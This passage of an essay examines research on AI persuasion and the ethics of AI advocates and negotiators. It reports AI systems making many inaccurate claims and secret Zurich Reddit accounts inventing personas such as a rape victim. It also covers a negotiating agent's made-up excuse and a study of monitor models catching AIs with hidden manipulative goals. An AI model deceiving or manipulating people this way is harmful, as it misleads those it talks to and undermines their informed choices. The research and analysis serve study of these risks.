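Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive. The researchers estimate that training with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 percentage points to a model's persuasive effect. But two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers thought differed only in their later training and not in size, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a scoring model that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. It raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. A limit based on persuasive power therefore requires measuring persuasion directly, because a model's size doesn't predict it well.

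When the AI made more claims, more of them were often false. In the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of all claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, against 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 percentage points and make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

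When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehood itself did not seem to help. Errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. An AI that checked its facts might therefore lose little of its influence, as long as checking did not leave it with much less to say.

However, listeners give an AI little reason to check its claims. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned a lot as often from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

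The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies they ended up making between four and five. The capped AI made about 12 in messages of similar length but was no more persuasive than they were. The debaters may have chosen better claims or fitted them more closely to what the listener had just written.

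Another possible explanation is that people argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while posing as a person or identifying itself as an AI. People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and were more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that people find it satisfying to change another person's mind, but assume an AI's position is fixed and don't bother trying. They then miss the chance to rehearse their own reasons, which would have made them harder to persuade. People who were told that the AI could change its mind argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank.

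This could account for part of the cap's effect. Nobody told the listeners in the 2026 experiments whether their partner was an AI, but a 294-word reply in under a second must have been a strong hint that it was. Listeners rated the capped AI 7.5 points more human-like, so perhaps more of them thought it was a person and argued back. An experiment could test this by telling every listener that their partner is an AI and varying only the speed and length of its replies. If Tomaino is right, disclosing that a persuader is an AI could make some people easier to persuade.

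### How much remains after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments rate their statements again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among the opinions they re-rated, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. Listeners from the donation experiment received another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

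The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but the decline is too large to doubt. It also fits the 2025 experiments, in which 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Most people seem to return nearly to their original views within a year of a single conversation with an AI.

Even a temporary effect can matter if a decision comes soon. A voter who talks to an AI the night before an election, or a buyer who signs the same afternoon, acts before most of the effect has worn off. People may also talk to an AI about the same subject every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

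### Why earlier studies found no clear lead

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders. The pooled effect was a Hedges' *g* of 0.02 in AI's favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' *g* divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of individual scores, so that studies using different scales can be compared. Researchers usually call a value of 0.2 small.

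That average combines very different studies. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3, which is now very old, to Claude 3.7. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message that the reader could not reply to. About three-quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. When they analysed the model, the topic and the format together, conversations favoured AI much more than single messages did, but they warn that 12 results are too few to support such an analysis with any confidence.

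Other experiments suggest that the format matters. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same model. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues gave 835 Americans texts on ten political questions. Texts that GPT-4 had tailored to each reader changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. A much smaller model was more persuasive with special training in persuasion than without it. A single page from an older model is therefore a poor test of how persuasive a current model can be in conversation.

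The pooled result is also fragile. Two of the researchers behind it helped build a system that carries out meta-analyses automatically, and *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of that system on a similar question. The system combined eight studies and found an advantage for AI of 0.143, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.23. Taherinezhad and colleagues regard this as close agreement with the human analysis because the two results differ by less than 0.2. But the two results lead to different conclusions about whether AI is more persuasive.

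The automatic result is also open to some doubt. The original meta-analysis's lead author judged one of the eight studies irrelevant because it measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them. The system's question also allowed comparisons with material that no human persuader had written, so its result is not purely a comparison of AI with people. Neither analysis is strong evidence against the 2026 experiments, which used newer models, live conversations and far stronger human opponents.

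### Whether it works outside the laboratory

The more serious doubt is whether these effects occur when nobody pays people to listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is much easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI costs between $48 and $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but not revolutionary, because AI can make the conversation itself almost free but doesn't reduce the cost of reaching voters.

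Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side. If those advertisements had won over many voters late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns that had used its models. None of the five campaigns gained a real audience, and some had used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else did.

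The election result is weak evidence because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Advertisements are also one-way messages, the format in which AI has done worst in experiments. OpenAI's first report came out in 2024, so it covers models much older than those that beat the debaters.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant, because texting is close to what the experimenters tested. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters, and only 1.7 per cent of those contacted replied. If everyone who replied moved by the full 12.9 pp, the average shift among all the voters contacted would be 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 pp. An elite debater with the same reply rate would achieve about 0.14 pp, so the AI's greater skill would add less than 0.1 pp. The campaign would gain far more from the number of copies of the chatbot it can run.

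On the other hand, 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more, compared with a typical 14 minutes in the laboratory. Evidently, a few people will talk politics with an AI at length without being paid.

Tadepalli also suggests that people who volunteer for such studies may not hold their opinions very strongly. The 2026 data give this only limited support, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over humans was larger among listeners who were initially more opposed to the statement. But someone can disagree with a policy without caring much about it, and the researchers accept that people who would never join such a conversation might respond differently. The listeners were also talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to human persuaders whom listeners already know and trust.

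Linch weighs the same kinds of evidence and places current AI between the median person and the median professional in persuasion. This is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of what AI has achieved in the world. Linch also defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and founding religions. An AI could be better than a world champion at a 14-minute written argument and still be mediocre at most of these.

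Linch describes a field experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts seem to have been better at changing minds than about 98 per cent of human users. They lied freely, and one pretended to be a rape victim. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, so people behaved as they normally would. However, they had come looking for someone to argue with, unlike most voters who receive a text message.

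The experiments and the election evidence therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest. The experimenters assigned partners at random, so their results can show how a conversation affects someone who takes part, but not how many people would take part unpaid. Reply rates help to estimate that number, while election results can't separate the effect of AI from everything else in the campaign. A campaign could learn much more by randomly assigning voters to receive texts from an AI, texts from a person or no texts, and then surveying all of them. Until someone does, the laboratory figures are probably the better guide for an AI advocate whose audience has agreed to listen, and Tadepalli's for anyone who plans to text strangers.

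## What an AI debater or advocate may do

Debaters and advocates change people's minds by methods that would look dishonest in a friend. They argue for positions they don't hold, pick the evidence that suits them and leave the other side to someone else. They also appeal to feelings, and American student debaters often speak at more than 300 words a minute. Few people object to these methods in a courtroom or a debating hall, but an AI that is more persuasive than experts may work mostly in private conversations.

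Suppose a German town is about to vote on reopening its public swimming pool, which would cost about €40 a year per household. A residents' group that can't afford professional canvassers sets up an AI to text 30,000 people and chat with anyone who replies. The AI's only instruction is to win votes for the pool. The group has to decide which of a human advocate's permissions the AI should have.

### What the permissions depend on

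| Permission | Main supporting condition | Formal debate | Private chat | Campaign of many chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing a side one does not believe | The audience knows the format | Survives | Survives if the listener knows the AI has a side | Survives if every listener knows |
| Selecting favourable evidence | A judge hears both sides | Survives | Fails unless the listener looks elsewhere | Fails, and outsiders rarely see what the AI wrote |
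| Leaving the other case to the opponent | An equal opponent | Survives if the opponent is about as good | Mostly fails, since only the listener can object | Mostly fails unless a rival campaign reaches the same people |
| Appealing to feeling | An opponent or judge can object | Survives | Weak | Weak, and some listeners will be vulnerable |
| Speaking fast | Equal time | Survives if the rules limit words as well as minutes | Fails | Fails |

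The audience's knowledge of the format matters because it affects how they interpret a speaker's silence. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) defines an honest act as one that gives the other person good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. On this account, a lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that hurt her client isn't being dishonest, provided she doesn't mislead the court, because supplying those facts is not her role. The same silence might be dishonest if a friend had asked her for the whole story.

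An AI's role is much less settled. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues note that people use the same systems as friends, research assistants, legal advisers and therapists, and that AI companies disagree about what the role should be. Someone who asked a chatbot for neutral advice about his boiler in the morning may expect the same neutrality from the pool campaign's AI in the evening. The AI's selection of facts could then mislead him even if every fact is true. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also think that only something people can properly treat as a person can be honest or dishonest. They leave open whether any AI qualifies, but the people who run the campaign certainly do.

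### When only the listener can object

The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer who appears before a judge in the other side's absence to disclose all the material facts she knows, including those that hurt her client. Lawyers are normally permitted to leave out the other side's case, but they lose that permission when nobody is there to present it.

Canvassers can be challenged even though they talk to people at home with no opponent present. Few voters expect them to list their candidate's faults, but the householder can argue back, and a canvasser for the rival party may visit the next day.

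The first of these protections is weaker against an AI, because people argue less with a partner they believe to be a machine, as Tomaino found. Tomaino's participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and residents might argue harder about €40 a year. Still, a campaign that gives a volunteer's script to an AI probably removes some of the resistance the volunteer would have met.

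Having the last word also helps a debater win. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four AI models debate one another before a weaker AI judge on 145 questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage because nobody could rebut its final argument. An AI canvasser that answers every message within a second can nearly always have the last word.

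The same experiments offer some reassurance about letting an AI argue a side it doesn't believe, because doing so doesn't seem to make it more persuasive, at least to an AI judge. Carro and colleagues first identified the answer each model gave consistently and treated that as its belief. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own answer, although another AI rated their arguments for the opposite answer more highly.

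The listener may still misread the AI's enthusiasm. A volunteer who gives up her evenings to talk about a swimming pool probably cares about it and has thought about it, and a neighbour can reasonably take that into account. The neighbour can't infer the same from an AI's enthusiasm, which shows only that someone instructed it to promote the pool.

### What an impression can miss

A listener who hears only one side has to act as both opponent and judge. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams et al., 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people do this well. The study's platform, PERSUASIO, hosted 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI set-ups built from three models. Then 3,234 people read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker in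 each pair.

All nine AI set-ups ranked above every student for impression. PERSUASIO also recorded who won under formal rules, where a debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. A student came first on that ranking, and students took five of the top ten places. The winning student ranked 15th for impression, and the AI set-up that made the best impression came 13th under the rules.

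The experiment had no independent judge, so it does not show that the AIs were merely glib or that a competent judge would see through them. Each AI decided whether it had conceded, so the formal ranking partly measures how readily a debater gives up. Only 36 of the debates matched a student against an AI, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and Robinson and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain the differences. The results do suggest that the debater who makes a good impression may not be the one who wins under formal rules, which makes a listener's impression a doubtful substitute for a judge who has heard both sides.

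### Equal time and appeals to feeling

UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 also gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands, although the humans were better at asking questions. Equal speaking time would not correct the imbalance in length, because an AI can write hundreds of words in the time a person needs for ten. A fair debate between them needs a word limit, which only the operator can impose in a private chat.

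AI seems to depend less than people do on appeals to feeling. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated thousands of conversations in which users asked five models for information or advice. Nobody had told the models to persuade, yet all but three of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, broadly defined. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69 per cent of replies. People answering similar questions on Reddit appealed more often to negative emotions and personal experience.

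However, the models changed their approach in conversations about mental health, where 53 per cent of replies used encouragement, compared with about 20 per cent overall. The users were simulated and an AI did the labelling, so the exact figures deserve some caution. A campaign could probably restrict its AI's emotional appeals without making it much less persuasive. The restriction would matter most for listeners who are frightened, grieving or ill, because no opponent or chairman is there to object.

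### The Zurich experiment

In a notorious test of AI advocacy, a University of Zurich team secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. The accounts' invented personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to guess the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the first could tailor its argument.

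The forum's rules required members to disclose AI-written comments. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, many members were furious. Reddit's chief lawyer called it morally and legally wrong, and the company said it would take legal action. The university's ethics committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the results. The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule, that disclosure would have spoiled the test, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

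A debater's permission to argue one side doesn't cover what these accounts did. Members of the forum accept one-sided arguments from strangers, but a human member who falsely claimed to have survived a rape would also have wronged them. Invented experience is worse than an insincere argument because listeners can assess an argument for themselves but have to take testimony on trust. The AI made this wrong easier to commit, since a small team could use it to pose as many different people and answer hundreds of strangers.

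Hidden identity is also central to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which defines influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion without revealing who is behind them or what they intend. The company had banned Russian accounts that promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel. The Russian campaign seems to have reached few people, but its operators went to great lengths to hide their origin. By this definition, the pool campaign would be running a small influence operation if its AI posed as a neighbour.

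### How well the remedies work

Labelling AI messages does little to reduce their effect. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw it labelled as the work of an expert AI, some as the work of a human policy expert, and some without a label. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though more than 90 per cent of those who saw one believed it. In a conversation, a label might increase the effect if it discourages people from arguing back.

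A label still lets the listener know whose claims he is weighing, which is reason enough to require one. It would help more if it named the campaign and the side, because a resident who reads only "You are chatting with an AI" can't tell that the AI will never recommend voting against the pool.

Better evidence supports using a second model to warn the listener. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions with an AI's help, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. For half of them, another model read the conversation and sent private warnings when it suspected manipulation. In the cases where the AI had a hidden goal, it achieved it 65.4 per cent of the time without the second model and 30.4 per cent of the time with it.

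The warning model, or warden, was weaker than the one it monitored. In simulations, even much weaker wardens gave useful protection, so a listener may not need an AI as capable as the one persuading him. But the warden also made honest assistants 8.6 percentage points less likely to bring people to the appropriate decision, partly because it raised false alarms, such as flagging an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering. A warden would have been very useful on r/ChangeMyView, but Wachowiak and colleagues tested hidden goals, so it may add less when a canvasser has openly declared its side.

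A third remedy is to make the AI state the strongest opposing case, but advocates have long raised objections in order to rebut them. In a 1999 review of persuasion experiments, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raised and rebutted objections were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that raised objections without answering them had no such advantage. An AI that summarised the case against the pool and then rebutted it could therefore win more votes than one that never mentioned it. To protect the listener, the opponents should supply the opposing case, and the AI should not rebut it in the same message.

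Duties of accuracy are perhaps the most promising remedy, because they restrain false advocacy more than true advocacy. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99 per cent of them true.

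In 2026 Costello and a larger team reported that GPT-4o could also argue people into conspiracy theories, about as effectively as it argued them out of them. But it became much worse at promoting them when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. A duty to be accurate still can't stop an AI from misleading people with well-chosen truths, which advocates normally use.

### What the EU and OpenAI require

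Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause forbids exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The ban probably wouldn't stop the canvasser, even if it posed as a neighbour, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion and a vote for a swimming pool is unlikely to count as significant harm.

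Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule doesn't require an AI to say which side it is on, but a separate EU regulation, which has applied since October 2025, requires political advertisements to name their sponsor. The AI Act also treats systems intended to influence voting as high-risk. The stricter duties for such systems were due in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

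OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, bases its approach to persuasion on the listener's agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), says models should be truthful about what they know and do, strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and follow relevant social and professional norms. The last two principles could conflict in the pool campaign, because an advocate's professional norms permit one-sidedness, while strengthening a voter's understanding seems to require more balance.

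The limits on large-scale manipulation are firmer. The red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ruled out using its models for targeted or scaled manipulation, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the red lines have not changed. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* discusses an earlier version that specifically prohibited targeted manipulation of political views. OpenAI's separate usage policies went further in 2025 and banned all political campaigning.

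A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested the much older GPT-4.1 and found that avoiding political manipulation was one of the principles the model followed less well. A campaign that relies on a developer's rules should therefore test its AI canvasser before using it.

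### The case for one-sided advocacy

One-sided argument can leave people better informed. The AI that talked people out of conspiracy theories argued only one side, and a balanced discussion of whether the moon landings were fake would have served those people worse. Even on questions where reasonable people disagree, a committed advocate may find arguments that a neutral summary would miss. Carro and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debates between strong models helped weaker judges reach more accurate conclusions. But those judges heard an advocate for each side, so the experiments support one-sided advocacy only where the other side also has an advocate.

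A stronger argument is that the rule favours the richer campaign. A wealthy taxpayers' association can pay human canvassers to argue against the pool, and they don't have to present the case for it, while the residents' AI has to present both sides. This is a real drawback, but the association can also buy an AI and can afford to text more people with it, so cheap advocacy helps poor causes most before rich ones adopt it. The group's lack of money also doesn't make residents any less entitled to an informed vote. The fairest answer is to keep the burden on the AI light, so that the group can still make its case forcefully.

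### A verdict for the pool canvasser

The canvasser can keep the permission to argue a side it doesn't believe. In its first message, it should say that it is an AI run by the residents' group and that it will argue for the pool. This disclosure restores the condition the permission depends on, with almost no downside.

The group should narrow the AI's permission to select evidence. The AI may open with the children who have nowhere to learn to swim, and it needn't volunteer every weakness in the plan. But it should check its factual claims, answer direct questions fully, and mention the €40 even if no one asks, since the vote is largely about whether the pool is worth the money.

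An AI that argues for a pool in private chats with residents should give up the human advocate's permission to leave the other case to the opponent, because no opponent is in the chat. Before a resident says how he will vote, the AI should send him a short statement written by the pool's opponents, without attaching a rebuttal. The AI could have the permission back in a public debate against a capable opponent.

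The permission to appeal to feeling should also be narrower for an AI. The AI may tell a true story about a family that used the pool if the family consents. It must not invent people or claim experiences of its own, and it should not use a fear or loss that a resident reveals. If someone mentions a relative who drowned, it should stop canvassing and offer to put them in touch with a volunteer.

The AI should not inherit the permission to speak fast, because nobody can give the resident equal time. The group could limit it to about 55 words a message, with a minute and a half between messages, since those limits brought AI down to the level of coached debaters. Even then, the AI would probably be more persuasive than the volunteer it replaces, so the group would still have its other duties.

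If residents replied at the 1.7 per cent rate of one recent chatbot campaign, about 510 of the 30,000 would chat with the AI. A dozen volunteers could hold that many conversations in a few weeks. At the same rate, a national party that texted 30 million people would have 510,000 conversations, which almost nobody outside the party would see. A campaign of that size should also publish its AI's instructions and let an independent body read a random sample of the chats.

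## What an AI negotiator may do

A negotiator who gets a better price usually gets it from the person she is talking to, whereas a canvasser can win a vote without the voter losing much. The AI that sells the $80,000 machine has to serve a client who wants $95,000 while dealing with a buyer who would rather pay $85,000. This conflict raises several questions about how the AI should treat the buyer, including whether it may bluff.

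### What human negotiators may do

American lawyers have some of the clearest written rules on honesty in bargaining. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer representing a client from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to anyone else. Under official comment 2 to Missouri's version, in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not statements of material fact, because negotiators conventionally don't treat them that way. So a lawyer who falsely claims that her client won't accept less than $95,000 usually hasn't broken the rule.

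The convention covers only a narrow class of lies. When Zach, the packaging-machine salesman, told Abe that other customers were interested in the machine, he made an ordinary claim of fact. A lawyer who invented rival customers would probably break the rule. The blog post *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)*, on Indisputably, notes that the word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions.

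Human negotiators have four other permissions. They may hide their reservation price by refusing to discuss it. They may praise what they are selling in vague terms, which lawyers call *puffery*. They may use deadlines, for example by making an offer that expires on Friday or concealing that they need a deal by Thursday. They may also stay silent about some of the other side's mistakes, since comment 1 gives lawyers no general duty to inform an opponent of relevant facts.

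A lawyer's freedom to stay silent has limits, because comment 1 treats a half-truth as a misrepresentation if it misleads as much as a false statement would. If the buyer asks about breakdowns, she may decline to answer, but she may not reply that the machine passed its inspection in May if she knows that it broke down in June.

### Where the law already considers unequal power

Rule 4.1 binds only lawyers, but anyone who sells a machine has to obey the law of fraud. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (Fleming, 1966), a California appeal court listed what a victim of fraud must show: the other side made a false statement, knew it was false and meant the victim to rely on it, and the victim justifiably relied on it and lost by doing so. A bluff about price usually isn't fraud because an experienced buyer has no good reason to believe it. If buyers come to assume that software only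 reports a limit someone has typed into it, they will have more reason to believe the same words from an AI. A statement that is an ordinary bluff from a human agent could then be fraud when an AI makes it.

The *Odorizzi* case is better known for its account of *undue influence*, which is persuasion that overcomes someone's will without convincing their judgment. In June 1964 police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a primary school teacher, for alleged homosexual activity. By his account, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the district superintendent and his headteacher came to his flat. They said he must resign at once, without time to consult a lawyer, and that if he refused, the district would dismiss him and publicise his arrest. He resigned. The criminal case collapsed a month later, but the district refused to take him back.

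The court allowed Odorizzi to sue. Fleming wrote for the court that undue influence can come from weakness on one side, strength on the other, or both. A normal person under extraordinary pressure is at as great a disadvantage as a weak person under ordinary pressure. This is close to a legal rule about capability gaps, although Fleming admitted that courts had rarely considered cases of normal people under extraordinary pressure.

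He also listed seven warning signs, several of which usually appear together:

- the discussion happens at an unusual time
- the parties complete the deal in an unusual place
- one side insists on finishing at once
- it dwells on the terrible consequences of delay
- several people work on one person
- that person has no adviser
- the other side claims there is no time to consult one

In a Michigan case, a land broker and four companions woke a woman at 1 a.m. to get her signature. An AI could easily reproduce some of these conditions without anyone intending it, because it will bargain at 1 a.m. with whoever opens the chat, and most of those people will be alone.

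The doctrine would still not cover much of what makes AI persuasive. In the experiments with human debaters, AI seemed to persuade mainly by supplying many facts, and if a buyer pays too much after reading forty plausible claims, his judgment has been convinced. Fleming also refused to release people from ordinary bad bargains. His example was a woman who buys a dress because the saleswoman used all her wiles, and then learns from a friend that it is unfashionable.

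Under the doctrine of *unconscionability*, a court can refuse to enforce a contract if one party had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. The leading American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965). A shop in Washington had sold Williams household goods on credit for years. An obscure clause spread each payment across everything she had bought, so she would own none of it until she had paid for all of it. She fell behind soon after buying a $515 stereo, having paid $1,400 of a total of $1,800, and the shop tried to take back everything it had sold her since 1957. The shop knew she was supporting seven children on $218 a month.

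The judges held that a court may refuse to enforce such a contract and sent the case back for a decision on whether this contract was one. They reasoned that a gross inequality of bargaining power often leaves the weaker side without a real choice. In a footnote, they cited older English cases in which one person had exploited another's "ignorance of arithmetic". Judge Danaher dissented, partly because Williams seemed to have understood her position and partly because poor customers need shops that will give them credit.

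These legal protections mainly cover extreme treatment. *Bargaining Power*, an article in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, observes that courts look for a "grossly disproportionate" mismatch rather than simple inequality, and have never properly defined bargaining power. Commentary on an arbitration bill in the Maine Legislature adds that courts don't often find contracts unconscionable. If the machine is worth $100,000 to the buyer, a judge is unlikely to release him from a contract to pay $95,000. An AI could slightly overcharge each of ten thousand buyers and stay well within the law.

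### Anthropic's office market

Small losses of this kind appeared in *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about which belongings they wanted to sell and what they might buy. Each employee had $100 to spend. AI agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on their behalf, and nobody could intervene.

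The researchers ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, and all its agents were Opus. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

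Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku both as a seller and as a buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In the most striking case, the same owner sold the same broken folding bike to the same colleague for $65 when Opus represented her and $38 when Haiku did.

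The employees do not seem to have minded, or perhaps even noticed. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

If people can't tell when a better agent has beaten theirs, it becomes harder to defend bluffing on the grounds that everyone knows it is part of the game. Carr's comparison with poker works partly because a poker player can see that she is losing. She can leave, practise, or find weaker opponents, so if she stays, that is some evidence that she accepts the risk. Someone who doesn't know that she is losing can't make that choice, and she has no reason to buy a better agent.

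However, the ratings have another possible explanation. Before the survey, Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets without saying which models had produced them, so the bike's owner could have seen both prices. Perhaps people thought $38 and $65 were both fair for a broken bike, or didn't care about a few dollars in a game with colleagues. They might be more attentive when selling a house.

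The price differences are firmer evidence, but they come from 69 volunteers at one AI company. They also depend on the mixed markets, where no goods changed hands. Anthropic warns that it may have overestimated the differences if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities to trade.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices. A rule that AI negotiators must be polite would therefore probably not save anyone money. A rule against inventing facts might be more useful. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent falsely said it had been busy moving into a new place. That did no harm, but a made-up story about hardship could easily win a discount.

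### Other contests between unequal negotiators

Larger simulations also suggest that weak agents cost their users money. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models negotiate over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Facing a strong seller, weaker buyers paid about 1 to 2 per cent more than a strong buyer did. On a $30,000 car, 2 per cent is $600, which few buyers would notice. Weaker sellers facing a strong buyer took in about 7 to 14 per cent less than a strong seller did.

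Some of the weaker buyers made the more basic mistake of revealing their budget when the seller asked, although they had been told to keep it private unless disclosure was necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure, even if it was above the list price, and the buyer accepted.

A more capable model does not always get the larger share. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, and the strongest never did. But the company that made a model was a more reliable predictor of who gained than the model's capability was. Alibaba's best model was the weakest seller against other companies' models and kept only 27 per cent of the gains from trade. Among OpenAI's models, the more capable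 one did get more. An operator therefore has to test bargaining itself to know how large the capability gap is there.

The division of the gains depended most on how patient the prompts made each side, which accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that Liang and Xu could explain. An operator can tell an AI to act as if waiting does the client no harm, whatever the client's real situation. A human seller whose rent is due on Monday would find that pretence harder to keep up.

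People also have trouble keeping track of everything under discussion. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people played tenants negotiating with GPT-4 as the landlord over one, three, five or seven issues, such as which utilities the rent would include. Their results held steady up to three issues, then fell at five and again at seven. A display that estimated which options the landlord would accept prevented the decline.

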